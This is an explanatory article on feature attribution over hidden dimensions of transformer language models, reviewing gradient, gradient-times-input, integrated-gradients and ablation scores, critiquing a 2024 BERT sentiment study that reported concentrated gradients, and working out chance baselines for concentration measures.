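# Do a few hidden dimensions carry most of a neural network's attribution?

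## What does it mean to attribute an output to hidden dimensions?

A neural language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and computes its predictions from these vectors. Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the parts of an input or of an internal representation. Most attribution work on language gives the credit to words, but gradient-based methods first compute a score for each entry of the vector. Some researchers who examined these scores found that a small share of the entries, or hidden dimensions, seemed to carry most of the total. How much this reveals about the model depends on which vector the researchers scored, which formula they used, and what they meant by "carry".

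### From a token to a vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up one row of a large table for each token. That row is the token's input embedding. Its length, d, is the same throughout the model. d is 768 in BERT-base, 1,600 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. Much of the work on this subject uses BERT-base, an older Google model.

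A stack of layers then revises the vector by addition. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward block, which transforms each token's vector on its own. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two sums:

h_mid = h + Attention(h and the vectors of other tokens)

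h_new = h_mid + Feedforward(h_mid)

Each block adds its output to the vector it receives. Dimension 401 after layer 5 is dimension 401 after layer 4 plus what layer 5's two blocks added, so an index keeps some continuity across layers. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a logit, or raw score, for each word in the vocabulary (or for each class, if the model is a fine-tuned classifier). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities.

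These additions make the vectors longer. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that the length grew from layer to layer, in some models extremely. Normalisation corrects for this growth. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the d entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, which always gives a vector of length √d. It then multiplies each dimension by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. RMSNorm, used in Llama and most other recent models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square instead.

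Normalisation matters for attribution because it makes each dimension's normalised value depend on the size of the others. RMSNorm, before its learned scale, leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (10, 1, 1, 1) into about (1.97, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20). The last three entries are the same in both original vectors, but the next block receives values about a fifth as large from them in the second case. Removing a very large dimension therefore changes the output both directly and by rescaling all the others.

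The other consequence concerns the learned scale. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, point out that in models that normalise before each block, one can fold this scale into the next weight matrix without changing what the network computes. So the same function can have a large value in some dimension multiplied by a small weight, or a small value multiplied by a large weight. The gradient with respect to that dimension differs between the two versions, but the product of gradient and value is the same.

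### Where researchers score the dimensions

Studies of "important dimensions" look at three different kinds of vector, and it is easy to miss which one a given result is about.

- **Input embeddings**, before any layer has run. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Intrinsic Dimension via Information Bottleneck for Explainable Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, scored the 768 dimensions of BERT's vectors here, and theirs is the sentiment study that reported concentrated gradients.
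- **Hidden states**, the vectors between layers or after the last one. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) concerns dimensions with unusually extreme values in the last layer.
- **Final text embeddings**, a single vector for a whole sentence or document, which people use for search or feed to a separate classifier. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) deals with these.

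A result for one of these may not hold for another. The table lookup gives "good" the same row in every sentence, so that row can only represent the word itself, while a hidden state also reflects the context. A final text embedding has no layers after it. It is usually the input to a small classifier trained later, so a score for one of the embedding's dimensions depends partly on that classifier.

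### Four ways to score a dimension

An attribution score explains a single number, and the choice of number can change the result. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) explained the logit, log-probability and probability of the same generated tokens and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens. The rank correlations were only 0.47 to 0.62.

Call the chosen number f(x), where x is the vector and xᵢ its i-th entry.

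The **gradient**, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as dimension i changes, with the others held still.

**Gradient times input** is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The idea comes from linear models, where practitioners routinely multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see what drove a prediction (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*). Gradient times input uses the gradient in place of the coefficient.

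**Integrated gradients**, which the same paper introduced, compares x with a baseline x′ that stands for absent information, often the zero vector. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property the authors call completeness.

**Ablation** replaces xᵢ with zero, or with its mean over many inputs, runs the model again, and records how far the output falls.

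For example, take the linear function f(x) = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.1x₃ and the input (1, 1, 60), so that f = 4 − 2 + 6 = 8. Suppose the mean vector over many inputs is (0, 0.5, 58), and that the third dimension is large for every input and hardly varies.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 3's share of the absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | −2 | 0.1 | 1.6% |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −2 | 6 | 50% |
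| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 4 | −2 | 6 | 50% |
| Ablation to zero | 4 | −2 | 6 | 50% |
| Ablation to the mean | 4 | −1 | 0.2 | 3.8% |

On a linear function without a constant term, gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero and ablation to zero are the same calculation. Integrated gradients from a baseline x′ gives weight times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and Nguyen used this exact answer to check his code. Dimension 3 ranks first when measured from zero, because it supplies most of the output, but last when measured from its usual value, because it would have been near 58 anyway. Neither answer is wrong, but readers learn little from a claim like "half the attribution sits in one dimension" unless the study names the reference point.

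Real networks are nonlinear, so the methods give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though setting x to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the method correctly gives 2 × ½ = 1.

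Ferrando and colleagues warn that setting a value in a vector to zero may produce a vector unlike any the model normally produces, and that this mismatch may be what damages the output. Ablation is also slow. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) says that it takes one forward pass per variable, while a single backward pass yields the gradient for all of them. For one token at one layer of BERT-base, that means 768 runs instead of one, which largely explains why so much of the evidence on dimensions rests on gradients.

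All four scores also work on hidden states, with the hidden value in place of xᵢ. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, added a variant called conductance, which measures how much of the integrated-gradients credit flows through a hidden unit.

### From dimension scores to word scores

To say which words mattered, we have to combine each word's d scores into one. The usual choices are the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values), the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), the mean, and the dot product of gradient and embedding, which is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. Researchers have not settled on one. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models by their attributions, uses the dot product, while *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the L2 norm of gradient times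 input.

The choice between the L2 norm and the sum can reverse a ranking. Suppose one word has the scores (3, −3, 0.1, 0.1) and another has (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first word ranks higher by L2 norm (4.2 versus 1), but the second ranks higher by sum (2 versus 0.2) because the first word's two large scores cancel.

Effects of this size occur in real models. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) used multilingual models to score the words of English sentences and their translations, reasoning that aligned words should get similar scores. When they computed gradient times input for each hidden dimension and took the mean to get a word's score, the average correlation between the two sets of word scores was .06. When they combined the same dimension scores with the L2 norm instead, it was .72.

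In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used a firmer ground truth. They planted artificial tokens in the training data that determined the label, confirmed that the model had learned to use them, and measured how often attribution methods ranked these tokens highest. For BERT, a norm of the gradient had a precision of .87 to 1.0 across nine setups, compared with .34 to .46 for the mean of the same gradient and .29 to .59 for the dot product. On an LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, the dot product did better in most of the setups, so norms are not better in general.

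Norms avoid cancellation, but a single large score can dominate the L2 norm, which affects how concentrated the attribution appears. Suppose a word has 768 dimension scores, one equal to 30 and the other 767 equal to 1. The large score makes up under 4% of the absolute total, but 54% of the total after squaring. Suppose a second word has a large score of 20 and 767 scores of 1.1. It scores higher than the first word in 767 of the 768 dimensions, and the L1 norm ranks it first (864 against 797). The L2 norm ranks it second (36 against 41) because of the one dimension where it scores lower.

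Similarity measures have the same problem because they are also sums over dimensions. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) showed that a few "rogue" dimensions can dominate the measured similarity between a model's hidden vectors. Cheng and colleagues raised the problem for attribution, objecting that the step from dimensions to words rests on the assumption that all dimensions are equally significant.

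### What "carry most" can mean

People often use "a few dimensions carry most of the attribution" to mean any of three claims, and each needs a different test. Let S be a small set of dimensions.

*Concentration* means only that the absolute (or squared) scores in S add up to a large share of the total. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) gives an example from a single attention head of Qwen2.5-0.5B, where two dimensions supply 46–49% of the total contribution at every text length tested. A large share of the total does not imply a large effect on the output. For example, dimension 3 in the table above holds half of the gradient-times-input total, but replacing it with its mean moves the output by only 0.2 out of 8.

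*Sufficiency* means that S alone is enough to do the task. The test keeps S, discards the other dimensions and measures accuracy. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) reports that as few as four embedding dimensions are enough for some linguistic properties of sentences. Accuracy can be measured with a new classifier trained on S or with the original model's remaining layers. The second test is much harder to pass because those layers were trained on the full vector and are not retrained on S, so a set that passes the first test may fail the second.

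*Necessity* means that the model fails without S, so the test removes S and keeps everything else. Zaman and Belinkov use the corresponding pair of measures for words. "Comprehensiveness" is the drop in the predicted probability after deleting the top-scoring words, and "sufficiency" is the drop after deleting all the others.

A set of dimensions can be necessary for a model's predictions without being sufficient, and vice versa. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* reports that setting the extreme last-layer dimensions to zero made predictions much worse, whereas zeroing a similar number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. But the extreme dimensions were not sufficient, since OPT-13B predicted the same token for almost every input when only they were left active. The text-embedding work shows roughly the opposite pattern. Embeddings from large language models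 lost almost nothing on classification when cut to about 128 dimensions, under 4% of the original number. Those 128 were the first dimensions in the vector and were not selected by any importance score, so it would be odd to call them necessary.

### Redundant and irrelevant dimensions

If a classifier performs just as well after most of the dimensions are removed, those dimensions may have been irrelevant, meaning they hold no information useful for the task, or redundant, meaning they hold useful information that the remaining dimensions also hold. The literature does not always distinguish between the two. Cheng and colleagues describe what their method removes as "redundant" in some places and "irrelevant" in others.

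Irrelevant dimensions can all be deleted at once without changing a classifier's predictions, but redundant ones can be deleted only if a copy remains. For example, let x₁ be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁, and let x₃ be random noise. A classifier predicts "positive" whenever x₁ + x₂ is above zero. Deleting either x₂ or x₃ alone leaves its predictions unchanged, so deleting one dimension at a time doesn't distinguish the copy from the noise. Deleting x₁ and x₂ together leaves the classifier with no information about the review. Training a probe, a small classifier, on the deleted dimension alone would also reveal the difference, because the probe would be perfectly accurate on x₂ and at chance on x₃.

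Gradient scores do not settle the question either. The functions f = x₁ and g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 give the same output for every review, but gradient times input puts all of f's score on dimension 1 and splits g's score evenly between dimensions 1 and 2. An analyst would therefore report complete concentration for f but not for g, even though the representation and the information in it are identical in both cases.

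## What did the study that reported concentrated gradients find?

Cheng and colleagues at East China Normal University state the claim most directly in a February 2024 paper. They wanted better explanations of a sentiment classifier, and they reported the uneven gradients in a short preliminary analysis to motivate a method that compresses BERT's input embeddings.

### The task, the classifier and the reviews

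In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a classifier receives a sentence and one thing it mentions, called the aspect, and labels the writer's opinion of that aspect as positive, negative or neutral. In "The pasta was delicious but the waiter was rude", the right label is "positive" for "pasta" and "negative" for "waiter". "Delicious" and "rude" are the opinion words, and a good explanation of the "pasta" label should point to "delicious".

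Gradients often fail to do this. An earlier paper by the same group, *Tell Model Where to Attend* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), found that gradient scores picked out unrelated words such as "say", "I" and "of". The group addressed this by training the classifier on expensive human annotations of the opinion words. The 2024 method doesn't need these annotations.

The preliminary analysis used BERT-SPC, a simple and common baseline. BERT-SPC joins the sentence and the aspect into one input for BERT-base, and the whole model is fine-tuned to predict the label.

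The four datasets, Lap14 (laptop reviews) and Res14, Res15 and Res16 (restaurant reviews), come from the 2014, 2015 and 2016 editions of SemEval, a series of language-processing contests. *Latent Opinions Transfer Network for Target-Oriented Opinion Words Extraction* (2020) explains that Fan and colleagues later marked the opinion words in them and removed cases without any. According to *Survey of Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis Datasets* (2022), most English restaurant datasets of this kind draw on Citysearch reviews of New York restaurants, and the laptop reviews are from Amazon. The datasets are small. In a version that *Knowing What, How and Why* (2019) built from the same annotations, each test set has between 455 and 862 aspect-opinion pairs.

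### Three findings about the 768 dimensions

Cheng and colleagues computed the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the input embeddings and plotted it across the 768 dimensions, for the opinion words and for all words. A few dimensions had values far above the rest. They concluded that only a small fraction of the dimensions contributes much to each prediction. The opinion words also had considerably larger gradients than other words.

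The study presents these plots as evidence of concentration, but it doesn't report the share of the total that the top dimensions hold. The top 100 might hold 30% or 90%. It also doesn't give a summary such as the participation ratio, which converts a set of scores into an effective number of dimensions. The study describes the plotted values as gradients, not gradient times input, so a dimension could stand out even if its own value were close to zero.

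Next they used the gradients to select the k most important dimensions and measured accuracy for different values of k. In most cases, the top 100 to 300 dimensions, or 13% to 39% of the total, gave about the same accuracy as all 768, and in some cases they did better.

This is a test of sufficiency, but the description leaves out details that determine how demanding it was. It doesn't specify whether the researchers set the other dimensions to zero or retrained the classifier without them. It also doesn't specify whether they chose one set of dimensions for a whole dataset or a new set for each sentence. If they chose a new set for each sentence, the selection already drew on the full model's response to that sentence, and the result would not show that any fixed set of 100 dimensions is enough. They also did not try random sets of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy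 is due to the gradient ranking.

The last finding concerns which dimensions recur. For each sample, the authors listed the 100 dimensions with the highest importance. In every dataset, about 80 dimensions appeared on this list for more than half of the samples. Dimension 401 was on it for 89% of the samples in Res14, where a dimension picked at random would be on it for 13%. These were the top three dimensions in each dataset:

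| Dataset | Top three dimensions |
|---|---|
| Lap14 | 145, 124, 401 |
| Res14 | 443, 175, 401 |
| Res15 | 401, 168, 218 |
| Res16 | 419, 145, 219 |

This is the strongest of the three findings, because noise that varied from sample to sample would not repeatedly put the same dimensions on the list. But the lists could still differ a good deal between samples. Each list has exactly 100 places, so if 80 dimensions each appear in just over half of the samples, they fill about 40 places on average, and the other 688 dimensions fill the remaining 60.

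A dimension could also recur without representing sentiment, because every sample passes through the same weights in the first layer. A dimension that those weights multiply by large numbers will tend to have a large gradient whatever the review is about. Running the same analysis on a BERT model fine-tuned for an unrelated task would help separate these explanations, but the study covered only sentiment.

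The researchers concluded that the important dimensions are similar within a dataset and differ between datasets. The table gives a reason to doubt that they differ between datasets. SemEval's organisers reused the 2015 restaurant reviews as training data in 2016, and the counts in *Knowing What, How and Why* are consistent with this. Its Res15 has 1,059 sentences in total, and the training and validation parts of its Res16 have 1,052. The two classifiers therefore learned from heavily overlapping reviews, yet their top three dimensions have no index in common. Some of the apparent variation between datasets may be variation between training runs. Training several classifiers on one dataset with different random seeds would settle this, but the study reports no such comparison.

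### How the compression method works

Cheng and colleagues decided that most dimensions were noise. They trained a small module between BERT's embedding table and its first layer to produce a much shorter vector for each word, rather than deleting the low-ranked dimensions. The whole method is called IBG, for Information Bottleneck-based Gradient.

An information bottleneck is a training objective for compression. The goal is a short vector x̂ that reveals as much as possible about the label y and as little as possible about the original embedding x. The loss to minimise is

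L = β · I(x; x̂) − I(y; x̂)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and β sets how heavily to penalise information about x. Neither term can be computed directly in practice, so the study uses computable substitutes for both.

1. Two trainable linear layers read the 768-number embedding x. One outputs a mean f_μ(x) and the other a noise scale f_ξ(x), each with as many entries as the short vector, for example 10.
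2. The module draws the short vector at random: x̂ = f_μ(x) + f_ξ(x) · z, where z is standard normal noise.
3. A penalty measures how far the distribution of x̂ for this word lies from a standard normal distribution q. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Averaged over words, this penalty is an upper bound on I(x; x̂), so reducing it limits how much x̂ can reveal about x.
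4. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, takes the place of −I(y; x̂).

The loss in training is then

L = cross-entropy + β · KL[p(x̂ | x), q(x̂)]

For one entry of x̂ with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the KL penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). When μ = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty is zero and the entry is pure noise that contains no information about the word. When μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the entry carries information and the penalty is about 2.3. So training should keep information in x̂ only where it lowers the classification loss enough to offset the penalty.

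Finally, a learned matrix W_up stretches the short vector back to 768 numbers, and the module adds the result to the original embedding:

x′ = x + W_up x̂

BERT's first layer receives x′. The original x stays frozen throughout training.

The method also changes how words are scored. It computes one score from the original embedding, |x · ∂F/∂x|, and another from the short vector, |x̂ · ∂F/∂x̂|, where F is the classifier's output. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with equal weights in the main experiments.

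### Results with and without the method

The authors measured performance by accuracy and macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall for one class, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the three classes with equal weight. If neutral labels are rare, a few of them can change macro-F1 by several points.

Two further measures assess the explanations. They resemble Zaman and Belinkov's pair but use accuracy instead of predicted probability. AOPC, the "area over the perturbation curve", is the average fall in accuracy after deleting the top-scoring words. Post-hoc accuracy is the classifier's accuracy when its input contains only the top-scoring words. Higher values on both measures indicate better explanations.

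Each cell below gives three results for BERT-SPC: the plain model, the model with the short vector but no information bottleneck, and the full method.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | AOPC | Post-hoc accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lap14 | 81.8 / 82.9 / 83.3 | 56.3 / 64.7 / 65.3 | 11.1 / 18.6 / 17.8 | 67.0 / 71.1 / 75.2 |
| Res14 | 90.5 / 90.9 / 91.3 | 72.0 / 74.6 / 76.3 | 9.9 / 28.9 / 28.4 | 62.7 / 72.7 / 84.2 |
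| Res15 | 88.0 / 89.4 / 89.4 | 61.7 / 76.1 / 78.3 | 10.6 / 17.3 / 17.3 | 76.7 / 78.6 / 81.3 |
| Res16 | 90.5 / 91.5 / 92.3 | 70.3 / 78.5 / 79.6 | 10.5 / 17.8 / 20.4 | 79.2 / 82.5 / 83.3 |

The full method beats the plain model throughout the table, by 0.8 to 1.9 points in accuracy and 4 to 17 in macro-F1. The paper's text reports F1 gains of more than 10 points on three datasets, but in its table only Res15 gained that much. Gains were similar for DualGCN-BERT, a stronger classifier that adds information about grammar, at 1 to 2 points in accuracy and 4 to 8 in macro-F1. Explanations of DualGCN-BERT improved less consistently. On Lap14 and Res14, an older technique called SmoothGrad, applied to the model without the new module, had higher post-hoc accuracy than the new method.

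The short vector without the information bottleneck already gives 60% to 92% of the improvement in macro-F1. It also has slightly higher AOPC than the full method on two of the four datasets. If the method works by discarding noise from irrelevant dimensions, the bottleneck should account for much of the gain, because it penalises surplus information. The bottleneck makes a clearer difference to post-hoc accuracy, most of all on Res14, where it adds 11.5 points.

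The size of the gains is also uncertain because the baseline scores differ between papers. *Tell Model Where to Attend* includes results for plain BERT-SPC on datasets with the same names, and the model's macro-F1 there differs from the 2024 figure by 4 to 14 points. Measured against the older Lap14 baseline of 62.8, the gain on that dataset would be 2.5 points instead of 9. Post-hoc accuracy for the plain model on Lap14 was 33.7 in 2023 and 67.0 in 2024, a bigger change than the new method produced on any dataset. The two papers used different learning rates and may have kept different numbers of words when measuring post-hoc accuracy (the 2023 paper kept five, and the 2024 paper does not give the number). On test sets of this size, the gains in accuracy amount to between six and nine extra correct answers per dataset. Cheng and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor a significance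 test.

The higher explanation scores may also not mean better explanations, because the plain model and the IBG model are different classifiers. A higher AOPC may mean that the new classifier depends more heavily on a few words, rather than that the scoring method finds them better. The study also varied the weights of the two word scores within the IBG model, which is a cleaner comparison. Giving more weight to the short vector produced only slightly higher AOPC and post-hoc accuracy than giving more weight to the original embedding. This suggests that much of the improvement came from changing the model.

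### Are ten dimensions enough?

The authors tried short vectors with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 300 entries. As the vectors got longer, performance and explanation scores rose and then fell, and the best size was always 10 or 20. They took this to mean that the method captures the essential information in the embeddings and removes the redundant part.

The experiment shows that a correction built from 10 or 20 numbers per word was more useful than a smaller or larger one. It does not test whether BERT needs only 10 of its 768 dimensions for this task, because the equation x′ = x + W_up x̂ adds the short vector to the full embedding, so the first layer still has access to the 768 original numbers. Testing that would require dropping x from the sum and feeding the first layer W_up x̂ alone.

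The sum also weakens the link between the method and the theory behind it. Cross-entropy can stand in for −I(y; x̂) if the classifier has to predict the label from x̂, but here it can use x instead. If W_up were zero and every entry of x̂ were pure noise, the KL penalty would be zero and x̂ would contain no information about the review, yet the classifier could still be as accurate as BERT-SPC with frozen embeddings. Low cross-entropy therefore does not guarantee that x̂ has kept the information about sentiment.

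Even a successful test with x removed would not confirm the preliminary finding, because each entry of x̂ is a weighted mixture of all 768 dimensions. A vector of 10 such mixtures does not single out dimension 401 or any other. The paper's term "intrinsic dimension" can obscure this. It means the smallest number of dimensions needed to represent some data or solve a problem, and those need not be coordinates of the original vector. For example, if every embedding had the form (t, t, …, t), one number would describe it completely, but no coordinate would matter more than another.

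### Related and later work

An independent group, Grósz, Virkkunen and colleagues (2023), had reported something similar a few months earlier in *Discovering Relevant Sub-spaces of BERT, Wav2Vec 2.0, ELECTRA and ViT Embeddings*. They used a small recurrent network to detect humour in football coaches' press conferences from the embeddings of pre-trained models. They scored each embedding dimension by integrated gradients from a zero baseline, kept the dimensions whose average attribution was above the mean, and trained a new network on those alone.

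For a multilingual BERT, this left 288 of 768 dimensions. The best of five runs scored .807 on the development data, compared with .811 for the full vector. These scores are areas under the ROC curve, where guessing gives .5. The average over the five runs was higher with the reduced vector, .784 against .764. For wav2vec 2.0, an audio model, keeping 216 of 1,024 dimensions raised the test score from .794 to .807. For the image model ViT, however, keeping 162 of 384 dimensions lowered the best development score from .828 to .770. According to the paper, this happened because ViT's attributions were more even, so the discarded dimensions still held useful information.

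Grósz and colleagues describe their procedure more clearly, and they trained a new network on the reduced vector, so their study does test whether the selected dimensions are sufficient for a new classifier. They also call the distribution of attributions exponential. If it is exactly exponential, about 37% of values lie above the mean, which matches their 288 out of 768 dimensions, and those values make up about 74% of the total, a figure missing from the 2024 paper. The distribution is uneven, but far from a handful of dimensions carrying nearly all the attribution. Neither paper includes a comparison with random subsets.

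Later researchers have made little use of the 2024 finding. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) cites the paper in one sentence, as an example of using intrinsic dimension to refine word embeddings. It studies 28 open-weight models, but it estimates the intrinsic dimension of their hidden states and does not examine gradients over coordinates. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (Fukuhata and Kano, 2025) is closer to the 2024 work because it reduces the same version of BERT to two or three dimensions. However, it finds those dimensions in the final layer by random sampling, not by gradient.

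The code link in Cheng and colleagues' paper is an unfilled template address, so a direct replication would have to start almost from scratch. It would also need to go beyond BERT-base and English reviews of laptops and restaurants. Cheng and colleagues modified two classifiers, both built on BERT, and left larger models such as LLaMA to future work.

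## How uneven would the scores be by chance?

Even if all 768 of BERT's dimensions were interchangeable, some would have large gradients by chance, and a small share of the dimensions would still hold much of the total. To judge whether real scores are more concentrated than that, we need a measure of concentration and the value it would take by chance. The chance levels below are calculated from probability theory, not measured on a model.

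### Three measures of concentration

Suppose four dimensions have the gradient-times-input scores (6, −2, 1, −1). The absolute values add up to 10, and the squares (36, 4, 1, 1) add up to 42.

The **top-k share** is the sum of the k largest absolute scores divided by the sum of all the absolute scores. The top-1 share here is 6/10, or 60%. With squared scores it is 36/42, or 86%.

The **Gini coefficient**, which economists use for inequality of income, is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when one dimension out of many has everything. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, sort the N absolute scores from smallest (c₁) to largest (c_N) and compute

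G = 1 − 2 · Σₖ (cₖ / Σc) · (N − k + ½) / N

For (1, 1, 2, 6) this gives 1 − 2 × (3.5 + 2.5 + 3 + 3) / 40 = 0.4.

The **participation ratio** is (Σ|sᵢ|)² / Σsᵢ², which here is 100/42, or about 2.4. It equals d when all d scores are the same size and 1 when only one is non-zero, so people read it as an effective number of dimensions. The version for squared scores, (Σsᵢ²)² / Σsᵢ⁴, is about 1.3 for the same list.

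Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini coefficient met them all. One criterion is that joining a list to an exact copy of itself should not change the result. The participation ratio fails because it doubles, from 2.4 to 4.8. A comparison between BERT-base and a model with 4,096 dimensions should therefore use the participation ratio divided by d. Another criterion is that adding zeros should increase concentration. Adding four zeros to the list raises the Gini coefficient from 0.4 to 0.7 but leaves the participation ratio at 2.4. The unchanged participation ratio isn't necessarily a fault if the aim is to count the dimensions that matter.

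Machine-learning papers more often apply the participation ratio to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix than to scores. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) is one example. This version measures how many directions the hidden vectors vary in. Those directions need not line up with individual dimensions, so a low value for the eigenvalues does not imply a low value for the scores, or the reverse. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that this version is highly biased when there are few samples.

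### What 768 random gradients look like

The simplest model of chance treats the 768 gradients as independent draws from one Gaussian distribution with mean zero. No dimension is special. Let p = k/768, and let t be the size that a standard Gaussian value exceeds, in either direction, with probability p. Then the top k dimensions hold about

- e^(−t²/2) of the absolute total, and
- p + 2tφ(t) of the squared total, where φ(t) = e^(−t²/2)/√(2π).

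For k = 100, p is 0.130 and t is 1.51, which gives 32% of the absolute total and 51% of the squared total.

For a standard Gaussian g, the averages of |g|, g² and g⁴ are √(2/π), 1 and 3. The expected participation ratio is therefore close to 768 × 2/π ≈ 489 for absolute values and 768/3 = 256 for squares.

Gradient times input gives more uneven scores because each score is the product of two numbers. If the values and gradients are independent Gaussians, their averages multiply too, and the ratios fall to 768 × (2/π)² ≈ 311 and 768/9 ≈ 85.

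| Scores for 768 dimensions | Top 100 | Top 300 | Gini | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian gradients, absolute | 32% | 69% | 0.41 | 489 |
| Gaussian gradients, squared | 51% | 86% | 0.64 | 256 |
| Products of two Gaussians, absolute | 46% | 81% | 0.57 | 311 |
| Products of two Gaussians, squared | 75% | 96% | 0.81 | 85 |

Physicists use the inverse of this ratio for random vectors. *Nonequilibrium quantum states emerging from flippable spins in random networks* (2025) gives the exact average of this inverse for squared components as 3/(M + 2) in M dimensions. For M = 768, that average corresponds to a ratio of about 257.

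A single draw would stay close to these figures. The 32%, for example, has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.

So a finding that 13% of the dimensions hold half of the squared gradient would not be evidence of concentration. Tall bars in a plot are weak evidence too, because the largest of 768 Gaussian values is typically about five times the median size, and the largest of 768 products of two Gaussians is about 16 times the median size. The bars in the plots that Cheng and colleagues published for their sentiment classifier would have to exceed these ratios to suggest concentration. If they averaged absolute gradients over many sentences before plotting, independent noise would have mostly evened out, and large bars would be stronger evidence.

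The exponential distribution of attributions that Grósz and colleagues described has a Gini coefficient of 0.5 and a participation ratio of 384. That is more uneven than Gaussian gradients but less uneven than products of Gaussians, although Grósz and colleagues also averaged over samples first. The attention head in Qwen2.5-0.5B is more uneven than products of Gaussians, which would put about 17% of the absolute total in the top two of its 64 dimensions, compared with the 46–49% observed.

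Real scores need not be Gaussian. If the mean is zero, the participation ratio for squares is d divided by the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports values from 3.2 to 3.9 for neuron activations across the 12 layers of a language model. Gradients with the same kurtosis would have a ratio of 197 to 240 instead of 256. Activations are not gradients, so this is only a rough indication that the Gaussian figures are about right.

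### Dimensions that recur across samples

Chance explains much less well why the same dimensions repeatedly rank in the top 100. If the scores were independent random noise for each sample, each dimension would be in the top 100 for about 13% of samples (100/768), with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points over 500 samples. A dimension in the top 100 for half of the samples would be more than 20 standard deviations above chance, and Cheng and colleagues found about 80 such dimensions in each dataset. Dimension 401 was in the top 100 for 89% of samples in Res14, which is even further above chance.

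This rules out fresh noise, but the underlying differences could still be small, depending on how the researchers combined the gradients for the words in a sentence. Suppose each sample supplies one gradient vector, and dimension 401's gradient is Gaussian with mean zero, like the others, but has a wider spread. It would need about 11 times the usual spread to make the top 100 in 89% of samples. If instead each sample's score is the average absolute gradient over 20 words, with independent gradients, averaging removes most of the noise and 1.5 times the usual spread is enough. A dimension would need only 1.2 times the usual spread to make the list in half of the samples. Cheng and colleagues do not say which procedure they used. Recurrence is therefore strong evidence that some dimensions consistently have larger gradients, but we can learn little from it about how much larger they are.

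Researchers can also estimate the effect of chance directly from their data. For recurrence, they could shuffle the dimension labels separately in each sample and count how often any label reaches the top 100. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) used a similar baseline to study neurons inside feedforward blocks, rather than hidden dimensions. It selected the five highest-scoring neurons per layer for each prompt, looked for groups among them, and measured how many prompts the groups explained. It then applied the same rules to a shuffled baseline. Gradients multiplied by standardised activations explained 9.0% of prompts, and gradients alone explained 6.3%. Scores based only on activations explained 2.5% to 2.7%, which might have looked like a small success if the shuffled baseline had not explained slightly more.

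Recurrence between datasets needs its own calculation. Dimension 401 is among the published top three for Lap14, Res14 and Res15, but not Res16. Suppose each list were an independent random draw of three dimensions. A given dimension would be on a given list with probability q = 3/768 = 1/256. The chance that some dimension appears on at least three of the four lists is then about

768 × [4q³(1 − q) + q⁴] ≈ 0.0002

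or one in 5,000. Dimension 145 also appears on two lists, which is less remarkable: two random lists out of the four would share a dimension about 7% of the time.

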